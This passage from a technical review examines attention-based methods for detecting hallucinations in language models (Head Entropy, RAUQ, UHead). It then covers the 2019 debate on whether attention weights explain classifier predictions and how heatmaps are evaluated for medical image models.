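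$$D = \sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{1/n} = \ln n \sum_i a_i + \sum_i a_i \ln a_i = \ln n - H$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy. As in Wang and colleagues' detector, $D$ and $H$ carry the same information at a fixed length.

Entropy and divergence from uniform attention can differ when text length varies. Attention spread evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.00 nats whether the text contains 20 tokens or 200. Its divergence is 0 in the short text and 2.30 nats in the long one, where nine-tenths of the tokens receive no attention.

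This difference adds very little in a linear detector. After averaging over the answer, the $\ln n$ term has the same value $\bar{L}$ for every head, so the weighted sum that the regression uses is

$$\sum_k w_k \bar{D}_k = \bar{L}\sum_k w_k - \sum_k w_k \bar{H}_k$$

A regression on Shannon entropies with one extra input for length could therefore make exactly the same predictions.

The study tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. AUROCs were 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they ranged from 0.77 for Llama to 0.95 for Qwen. On TriviaQA they were 0.84 to 0.85, but Llama and Mistral have identical AUROCs, accuracies and calibration errors there, with identical standard deviations, so one model's results are probably a copy of the other's.

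On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the detector reached 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a score based on the average token probability and 0.70 for two methods that sample several answers. Van Dijk took the comparison figures from another paper instead of running the methods on the same answers. The detector also had an advantage over the probability and sampling scores because it was trained on labelled HotpotQA answers and they were not.

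Longer answers were more often wrong on TriviaQA. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.36 as a score for correctness, so treating shorter answers as more reliable would give 0.64. Van Dijk calls relations like this one weak and concludes that they don't explain the results. They probably don't explain all of an AUROC above 0.8, but a detector with access to length could achieve part of that performance by using it. The study doesn't test whether attention improves on a detector that already uses length.

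### Focused attention in wrong answers

The most extreme concentration of attention occurred more often in wrong answers. This is unexpected, because the study's introduction suggests that reliable knowledge comes with concentrated attention and uncertainty with diffuse attention. The result fits another suggestion in the paper, that hallucinations occur when attention locks onto misleading tokens. It fits less well with the idea behind Head Entropy, that focused patterns are the well-learned ones.

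Length might also explain some of this. For each answer, the study took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence over the tokens. In an answer of a few words, the 99th percentile is close to the highest value, and a longer answer has more chances to produce a high value. The maximum possible divergence, $\ln n$, also grows as the text gets longer. Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length would remove both effects.

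Names had higher divergence than other words and made up about 73% of the most extreme 1% of words on TriviaQA. An answer that lists several names would therefore tend to show more extreme attention than an answer with one, even if the model's uncertainty were the same for both.

No small group of heads was essential. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest coefficients from the Llama detector, AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.858 to 0.872. The remaining heads must carry much of the same information as those removed. The heads with large coefficients are useful for prediction, but this result gives no reason to think that the model represents its uncertainty specifically in them.

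The selected heads also changed with the task, and none was selected for all four datasets. No head position was selected in all three models either. This is expected because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 5 in a Llama layer has no more in common with head 5 in a Qwen layer than with any other head in that Qwen layer.

### RAUQ: attention to the previous word

Labelled answers are expensive, and detectors trained on them tend to perform worse on new tasks. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a method called Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ).

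They started from a pattern in how much attention each generated token gives to the one before it. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama-3.1-8B answered that it was a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 gave the previous token high weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Most other heads gave the previous token little weight throughout. The team found similar heads in other models. On TruthfulQA, the average weight from such a head was also lower for bad answers than for good ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they averaged over all heads in the layer.

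RAUQ does not search for heads with such drops, since that would require knowing where the errors are. In each layer $l$, it picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token over the answer's $N$ tokens:

$$h_l = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}$$

Attention to the previous token can drop furthest in heads that usually give that token a lot of weight. The rule selects heads separately for each answer, but in most layers it selected the same head for more than 90% of answers. Choosing heads using a small labelled set gave similar results.

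The method then combines the weights of that head with the probabilities of the tokens. The confidence of the first token is its probability, $c_1 = p_1$. For later tokens,

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

so doubt about an early token carries over to the tokens that depend on it. RAUQ averages $-\ln c_i$ over the answer to get an uncertainty for each layer, and takes the highest value among the middle third of the layers.

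Suppose an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The only difference between the two rows is the attention from the second token to the first:

| Attention from the second and third tokens | Confidence of the three tokens | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.90, 0.61, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.1, 0.6 | 0.90, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.89 |

A single drop in attention doubles the uncertainty, although the model's probabilities are the same in both rows.

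### What attention adds in RAUQ

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on nine models, with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, and twelve datasets covering question answering, summarization and translation. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects the most uncertain ones, up to half of the total. A PRR of 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 is perfect. PRR is closely related to the area under the risk-coverage curve, but it also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation.

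RAUQ had the best average score on question answering and translation with each of the four main models, and the best or second-best on summarization. It added 0.3% to the time needed to generate an answer, whereas methods that sample several answers added about 400% to 800%.

To find out what attention contributes, the researchers removed the attention weight from the formula. The score then depends only on the probabilities of the current and earlier tokens. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

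| Dataset | PRR without attention | PRR with attention |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.273 | 0.506 |
| WMT19 (translation) | 0.313 | 0.509 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.475 | 0.549 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.279 | 0.323 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.267 | 0.265 |
| MedQuAD (medical questions) | 0.273 | 0.249 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.330 | 0.413 |

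Attention helped a lot on some tasks but made little or no difference on others, including the medical questions. It was weak on its own, with an average PRR of only 0.144 for an attention score adapted from LLM-Check and limited to the answer tokens and the heads that RAUQ selects.

The gain from 0.330 to 0.413 may not come entirely from drops in attention at wrong words. Multiplying by the attention weight also lowers the confidence of every token after the first. In the example with attention steady at 0.6, confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.61 and then 0.47, and in a long answer it would approach 0.35. With the same probabilities and attention throughout, uncertainty would be 0.11 for a one-token answer but about 1.06 for a very long one. RAUQ therefore assigns higher uncertainty to longer answers, while the version without attention does not. If longer answers are more often wrong, as they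 were on TriviaQA, this alone would improve the ranking.

Replacing the attention weight with a constant such as 0.6 would test this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It does include a variant that divides each attention weight by the running average for the same head, which preserves sudden drops but removes the general level. This variant had an average PRR of 0.289, lower than the version without attention. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that the absolute weight is the better indicator. The result also suggests that sudden drops like the one at "falcon" are not the main source of the improvement.

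Another reason to be cautious about chat models is that attention can contribute only a small part of their score. For base models, which are trained only to continue text, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the term with attention gets most of the weight. For models trained to follow instructions, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaced the token probability with a score based on predictive entropy. RAUQ still had the best average among the methods compared on these models, but the researchers ran the comparison with and without attention on a base model.

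### UHead: a small network that reads the attention

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, give the detector much more information. UHead is a small transformer, with about 10 million parameters, that they attach to a finished language model. It estimates whether each factual claim in a generated text is a hallucination. (Despite the name, it is not an attention head.) For every generated token, it receives two kinds of input:

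- the attention weights to the few tokens before it, in every head of every layer
- the logarithms of the highest token probabilities at that point

Two to five previous tokens were usually enough. The detector can learn combinations of heads and tokens that a logistic regression on averages would miss.

The team generated about 3,300 texts, mostly biographies of well-known people, and used GPT-4o to divide them into claims and label each one as supported or unsupported. This cost about $100 per language model. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, UHead learned to predict GPT-4o's judgements, and a prediction that matches a GPT-4o mistake counts as correct in the test scores.

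The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. A random score gets a value equal to the share of unsupported claims, so the first row below shows how common they were. The detectors trained on labels had learned only from biographies. All results are for Mistral-7B:

| Score | Biographies | Movies | Inventions | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
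| Mean token entropy | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Best untrained method (CCP) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Hidden-state classifier (SAPLMA) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| UHead | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

CCP refines token probability and is designed to exclude uncertainty about wording. UHead performed best on seven of the eight topics tested and added only about 5% to the computing time. UHead versions trained on English biographies also worked on Russian, Chinese and German ones.

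The researchers trained the same small transformer on different inputs to compare them. On biographies set aside for development, attention weights combined with token probabilities scored 64.2 (on a scale of 0 to 100), the Lookback Lens ratios 60.9 and hidden states 58.2. Adding hidden states to attention and probabilities reduced the score to 58.9, because the detector began to memorise its training data after one to three rounds. Attention seems to be a better input than hidden states when a detector learns from only a few thousand texts.

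However, no version of the detector used token probabilities alone, so it is unclear how much of the 64.2 depends on attention. The comparison with mean token entropy doesn't answer this, because UHead is trained on labeled claims and mean token entropy involves no training. A small network trained on the same claims with only the probabilities might close much of the gap between the two, or hardly any of it.

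The UHead and RAUQ papers both link errors to attention to the immediately preceding token. In Shelmanov and colleagues' analysis, this attention had the strongest correlation with hallucination, and only a few heads showed more than a negligible correlation. The two teams share several members, including the lead researchers of both papers, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

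### Why a displayed map doesn't show the signal

The signal can run in opposite directions in different heads, as Wang and colleagues also found in vision-language models, so averaging can cancel it. Imagine two heads with these entropies:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Head B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average of the two | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Subtracting B from A perfectly separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, while the average of A and B is useless. Head Entropy has both positive and negative coefficients, and UHead's developers found some heads with positive correlations and others with negative ones.

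Displaying a single head would help only viewers who knew which of perhaps a thousand heads to choose and what entropy is normal for that head in a text of that length. The usual overlay shows how the model distributed its attention over the question or the image, so it also omits the attention RAUQ uses, from one word of the answer to the word before it.

### Added value and selective prediction

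All four methods can rank answers by their chance of being wrong, but only RAUQ's evaluation measures what attention adds to confidence:

| Method | Labelled data for each detector | Tested with and without attention? | Measure of selective prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Entropy | 50,000 answers, though about 10,000 are enough | No | No |
| Divergence from even attention | 272 to 2,000 answers | No | No |
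| RAUQ | None, apart from a small set used once to choose $\alpha$ | Yes | Yes, PRR |
| UHead | Claims from about 3,300 texts | No | No |

RAUQ's main results don't include the error rate at a given coverage, which a hospital would need to set a threshold. They give the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which summarises the rejection curve in one number and, for most of the datasets, is based on an automatic quality score instead of a count of errors.

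Vazhentsev and colleagues also examined the wrong answers that RAUQ scored as least uncertain. Most repeated common misconceptions. Such claims probably appear many times in a model's training data, so the model can produce them with high probability and ordinary attention patterns. RAUQ would miss these errors for the same reason that confidence scores do.

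## Whether attention weights explain predictions: the tests on text classifiers

Detectors such as Head Entropy and UHead need only a statistical link between attention and errors. Someone who concludes from a scattered map that the model failed to find the relevant input also assumes that the weights determined the output. In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested that assumption on text classifiers and drew different conclusions.

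The classifiers in these tests were much simpler than current language models. Most used a recurrent network, often an LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Because only one layer follows the attention layer, the attention weights should be more likely to explain the output than in a deep transformer.

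### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

"Attention Is Not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word. The paper compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

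For LSTM classifiers, the average correlation between ranking words by attention and ranking them by gradient was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, so the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order. The correlation was only about 0.1 when the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

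Low agreement between two importance measures doesn't show which one is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of importance measures and rejected agreement as a test. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. But on most of their datasets, those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, so noise from irrelevant words can't fully explain attention's low agreement with them.

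"Attention Is Not Explanation" tested whether different weights change the prediction by shuffling the weights of each text 100 times and recording the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the classifier gave most weight to the word "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ from the originals as much as possible while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the probability stayed at 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum.

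Patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in a hospital discharge summary can reveal this diagnosis, and moving attention weight off those words changed the prediction greatly.

### Why the output can stay the same

Suppose a text has two words, and the hidden state at each is a single number, 2.0 for the first and 2.1 for the second. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 2.01, while the reversed weights give 2.09. Reversing the weights changes which word appears to explain the prediction, but it hardly changes the output, which stays between 2.0 and 2.1 whatever the weights are.

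The weights matter much more when the hidden states disagree. In this table, the numbers in parentheses are the probabilities of the positive class if the average is the input to a logistic function:

| Hidden states | Weights 0.9, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.9 | Weights 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 2.01 (0.88) | 2.09 (0.89) | 2.05 (0.89) |
| −2.0 and 2.1 | −1.59 (0.17) | 1.69 (0.84) | 0.05 (0.51) |
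| Attention entropy | 0.33 nats | 0.33 nats | 0.69 nats |

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, showed that the real classifiers have the same structure. The last layer is linear and the weights sum to 1, so

$$W\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big) + b = \sum_i a_i\,(W h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, and $W$ and $b$ are the parameters of the last layer. The final score is therefore a weighted average of the scores the classifier would give to each hidden state alone.

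In an ordinary LSTM classifier, the probabilities computed from each hidden state alone can be nearly equal. Tutek and Šnajder plotted them for a sentence from a film review and found that most words, including neutral ones, gave almost the same probability as the whole sentence. On AG News, a set of news articles, the average probability from a single hidden state was 0.89. The LSTM carries information from word to word, so the hidden state at "was" may already contain the negative sentiment of "waste". A high attention weight on "was" is therefore not evidence that the word itself mattered.

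Training also has little effect on the weights when the hidden states agree. If $o$ is the weighted average, its sensitivity to the attention score $s_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(h_i - o)$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output's sensitivity to the second score is 0.1 × (2.1 − 2.01) = 0.009 for the near-equal states and 0.1 × (2.1 + 1.59) = 0.369 for the opposed ones. During training, the same gradient on the output would therefore produce a gradient on the second score about 41 times as large for the opposed states. When the states are nearly equal, the weights depend largely on chance or on what the layer learned from other texts.

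### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, and ignored how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes.

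Removing the item with the most attention usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in classifiers that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. One reason is redundancy. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Attention usually beat the random ranking but often lost to the gradient. In every classifier with an encoder (a network that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where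 the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

In classifiers without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and far fewer removals were enough to change the prediction. Similarly, Jain and Wallace found higher correlations for models that process each word separately. Attention weights are a better guide to a word's importance when each hidden state represents only that word.

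### The reply: "Attention is not not Explanation"

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to what Jain and Wallace inferred from alternative weights.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention by training the same LSTM classifier with its attention weights fixed at equal values. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. The paper dropped both news datasets, on the grounds that attention can't explain predictions on a task that doesn't need it.

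The objection succeeds, since changing the attention weights should have little effect on a task that doesn't need them. But it doesn't help someone reading an attention map from a news classifier. A trained classifier can also depend on its attention weights even if a new one could be trained without them. On IMDb, Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifier scored 2.3 F1 points lower (on a scale of 0 to 100) when trained with equal weights, whereas a similar classifier dropped 10 points when Tutek and Šnajder made its weights equal after training.

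Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention maps normally vary. To provide one, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight classifiers per task that differed only in their random starting weights. The maps stayed similar for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's very different attention weights for those patients are therefore less remarkable than they seemed. The correction is fair, but a map that depends on the random starting weights is not a very good explanation.

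Their main technical objection was that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, with the rest of the classifier frozen. Perhaps no single attention layer could produce all those weights. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial classifiers to minimise, for each text,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_a \,\|\, a_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the predicted probabilities of the adversary $a$ and the original classifier $b$. The second rewards the adversary for attention weights that differ from the original classifier's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward.

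For the same change in predictions, these adversaries' attention weights differed less from the original's than those found by the separate searches, so Jain and Wallace had overstated how easy the weights are to manipulate. Very different maps were still possible, however. On IMDb, the attention weights of one adversary diverged from the original's by 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, but its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar divergence.

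In the last test, they passed attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word by itself. These are its F1 scores with different weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
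| Adversarial LSTM classifier | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple classifier learned, and the adversary's weights worked badly on three of the four tasks. This is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights that contain information about which words matter for the task.

This is weaker evidence about how the LSTM reached its decisions. The IMDb adversary performed as well as the original model, even though its attention weights reduced the simple classifier's score to 0.700. The LSTM can probably use such weights because each hidden state contains information from the rest of the text.

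Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one possible explanation, so the existence of others doesn't refute it. This argument works for readers who want a plausible explanation. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversarial weights are a reason for caution when readers want a faithful explanation.

### Support or opposition

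Attention weights are never negative, so a map can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the item $x^*$ with the highest weight and calculated the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

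$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, removing the highlighted item raised the model's confidence, so the item had been counting against the prediction. They call this a faithfulness violation. For example, a classifier might label a restaurant review negative and give high weight to both "horrible garbage" and "good service", although the second phrase is evidence against that label.

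The violation rate for raw attention weights was 31% on Yelp reviews, 28% on AG News and 40% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

Attention weights don't give a direction, but the missing sign is only part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights by the absolute value of the gradient, the scores still had no sign, yet the rates fell to 15%, 7% and 25%. Raw attention must therefore also have picked the wrong items in many cases.

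Entropy ignores where the weight lies, so it can't reveal the direction either.

### Attempts to make attention more faithful

Tutek and Šnajder tried two ways to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. One penalised the distance between the hidden state and the word's input vector, and the other trained the classifier to predict masked words as well as classify the text. On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13 points for the ordinary classifier, 43 points with the distance penalty and 27 points with the word-prediction task. When the learned weights were not shuffled, each change to training lowered F1 by only about one point.

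The predictions therefore depended much more on the weights. This rules out many alternative maps but doesn't prove that the remaining one is right, and Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that it does.

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) multiplied each hidden state by a learned score that depends only on the word, not its context. They tested five encoders, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top, and counted how many words they had to delete to change a decision.

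The simplest version of their method helped most when they ranked words by attention times gradient. With BERT, the share of words they had to delete fell from 52% to 29% with this ranking, and from 59% to 46% when they ranked words by raw attention. But across all encoders, deleting only the most attended word changed fewer decisions than before (7.3% instead of 8.4% with one type of attention, 4.3% instead of 5.4% with the other). The method therefore made the maps slightly less useful to someone who looks mainly at the brightest word.

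### From LSTMs to transformers

The 2019 results don't carry over directly to transformers, which have many attention layers and residual connections. The evidence suggests that depth makes attention harder to interpret. In a preliminary experiment on IMDb, Tutek and Šnajder found that shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13 points with one LSTM layer, 4 with two and 1 with three. Liu and colleagues found more violations as they added layers, and most explanation methods did worse on their two transformers than on simpler models.

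Chaszczewicz described the debate as still open in 2023 and cited researchers who found attention more informative for some language tasks than for others. The task also made a difference in the *AnswerMap* experiments on a vision-language transformer, where hiding the most attended part of an image mattered more than hiding random parts only for questions about written text. It therefore seems more useful to run a removal test on the model and task in question than to decide in general whether attention is an explanation.

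### Whether the maps help people

Even a faithful map might not help its users. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested this with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in machine learning. The title is misleading because the study used a convolutional network that identifies birds in photographs and has no attention layer. The "attention" maps were Grad-CAM and four other kinds of heatmap.

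Akula and Zhu randomly assigned the participants to nine groups. Five groups each saw one kind of heatmap, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the network's predictions. After a practice phase, the participants judged which images the network would classify correctly.

The study is relevant to deferral because of how it defines trust. Positive trust is the share of correctly classified images that a participant expected the network to get right, and negative trust is the share of misclassified images that the participant expected it to get wrong. Someone who expects every prediction to be right scores 100% on positive trust and 0% on negative trust. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two, so it measures how well a person tells the network's correct predictions from its errors.

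None of the five heatmaps produced significantly higher trust or reliance than no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heatmaps. One gave the importance of concepts such as stripes, and the other showed what would have to change in the image for the network to predict a different bird. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and that of the concept-based explanations at 7.4.

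With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants saw the explanations during practice, so the result may also be better evidence about whether heatmaps help people learn a network's general strengths than about whether a single heatmap reveals a particular error.

### What this means for uncertainty

These experiments undermine the idea that scattered attention indicates an uncertain model. With hidden states of 2.0 and 2.1, equal weights double the attention entropy but leave the predicted probability at about 0.89, so the prediction is no less certain. With states of −2.0 and 2.1, equal weights lower the probability to 0.51, but that probability would already flag the case without the attention map.

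A statistical link between attention entropy and errors is still possible. Shuffling the weights moves them between words without changing their values, so all 100 shuffled versions have the same entropy as the original. Jain and Wallace's shuffling test therefore provides no evidence either way about this link. The other 2019 tests did not compare the weights of right and wrong predictions.

Attention can also predict errors without causing them. The attention layer computes its scores from the hidden states, and a text full of unfamiliar words might produce hidden states that lead to both evenly spread weights and a wrong answer. Replacing those weights would not correct the answer, but their high entropy would still be a valid sign that the answer may be wrong.

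A link between attention entropy and errors could disappear after retraining. Wiegreffe and Pinter's IMDb adversary had very different attention weights from the original classifier but gave almost the same probabilities, so it must have made mostly the same errors. In the extreme case, a classifier whose weights are fixed to be equal has a normalised entropy of 1 for every text, so its entropy can't predict any errors, although its F1 on IMDb was only 2.3 points lower than the original's. Developers who want to use entropy for deferral would have to test it again on each new version of a model.

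Tutek and Šnajder also suspect that information spreads between hidden states only when the classifier is confident. If so, this matters for deferral, because the weights would have the least influence on confident predictions, including the confident errors that a second signal would need to catch. They base this on a few plotted sentences, but shuffling the weights and comparing the effect on confident and less confident predictions would be an easy test.

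## Whether heatmaps explain medical image models

The 2019 experiments changed the attention weights inside text classifiers. Medical imaging researchers usually leave the model unchanged and test its heatmap, either by comparing it with an expert's outline of the disease or by hiding the parts of the image it highlights and measuring how much the model's output changes.

### Overlap with an expert's outline

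The simplest overlap test is the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the expert's outline. A stricter measure is intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. *HybridCATNet*, which presents a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays, reports typical results. Its Grad-CAM maps had an IoU of 0.812 with the annotated regions, and clinicians rated the maps' coherence at 4.6 out of 5.

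Both numbers measure plausibility. The outlines mark where the disease is, and a radiologist can draw them without knowing anything about the model. For the imagined classifier that relies on a hospital's marker, a faithful map would score zero. A blurry patch over the lungs would often score well, even if someone drew it without running the model.

A hospital also can't use overlap to decide whether to defer a new patient, because nobody has outlined the disease yet.

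### Removing and inserting parts of the image

In the deletion test, researchers remove parts of the image in order from most to least highlighted and record the model's probability for a class after each step. If the map ranks the parts well, the probability falls quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the parts in the same order. With a good map, the probability rises quickly and the area is large.

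Take an image with four patches, where the model relies mainly on one of them:

| Share of the image removed | Probability, most highlighted first | Probability, least highlighted first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The area under the first curve is 0.275, and the area under the second is 0.725. If both tests fill the gaps in the same way, inserting the most highlighted patches first produces the same images as removing the least highlighted patches first, in reverse order. The insertion area is therefore also 0.725.

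A random order has the same expected area in both tests, so insertion minus deletion should be about 0 for a map that carries no information. The difference is 0.45 in the example. A negative difference means that the map ranks the parts worse than chance.

### Two comparisons with different winners

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, tested how well attention maps overlap with the diseased areas in medical images. For each of four medical tasks, they trained a vision transformer from four sets of initial weights: one random, one pretrained on everyday photographs with labels, and two pretrained on everyday photographs with methods that need no labels (DINO and MAE). Medical experts drew a box around the disease in 50 images for each task.

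The researchers compared Grad-CAM, raw attention from the class token in the last layer, and a method designed for transformers by Chefer and colleagues, which passes relevance scores and gradients back through all the layers. These are the averages over the four models for each task:

| Task | Hits: Grad-CAM | Hits: attention | Hits: Chefer | IoU: Grad-CAM | IoU: attention | IoU: Chefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
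| Colon polyps | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Breast tumours | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Bone abnormalities | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Attention beat Grad-CAM on every task. It also had a slightly higher hit rate than the Chefer method, but the Chefer method had a higher IoU for 13 of the 16 models. Chung and colleagues recommend attention for finding the most important point and the Chefer method for everything else. With 50 images, a hit rate of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the small gaps between these two methods could be due to chance.

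The results for individual models suggest that overlap should not be treated as faithfulness. Two polyp detectors were almost equally accurate (99.7% and 99.6%), but their attention hit the polyp in 36% and 96% of the images, respectively. For the oesophagus, the least accurate model (69%) had the highest hit rate (98%). Chung and colleagues point out that the boxes for this task are so large that almost any map scores well, and recommend exact outlines instead.

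Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, favoured Grad-CAM over gradient attention rollout. They ran deletion and insertion tests on 520 blood cell images and 117 breast ultrasound images, using four pretrained transformers. Gradient attention rollout multiplies the attention weights by gradients for the predicted class before it combines the layers. Unlike ordinary rollout, it gives a different map for each class.

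Barekatain and Glocker report that Grad-CAM consistently did better, that it worked best with the DINO model, and that rollout produced scattered maps. Subtracting their deletion areas from their insertion areas gives a more mixed picture:

| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
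| DeiT | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| DINO | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Swin | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

Grad-CAM with DINO is the clear winner. But on blood cells, Grad-CAM appears to have ranked the pixels worse than chance for two of the four models. On the deletion test alone, rollout beat Grad-CAM for ViT and Swin on both datasets. Rollout's own scores are close to zero throughout, so its maps contained little information about which pixels mattered. (Zero is only an approximate baseline here, because the two tests may have filled the gaps differently.)

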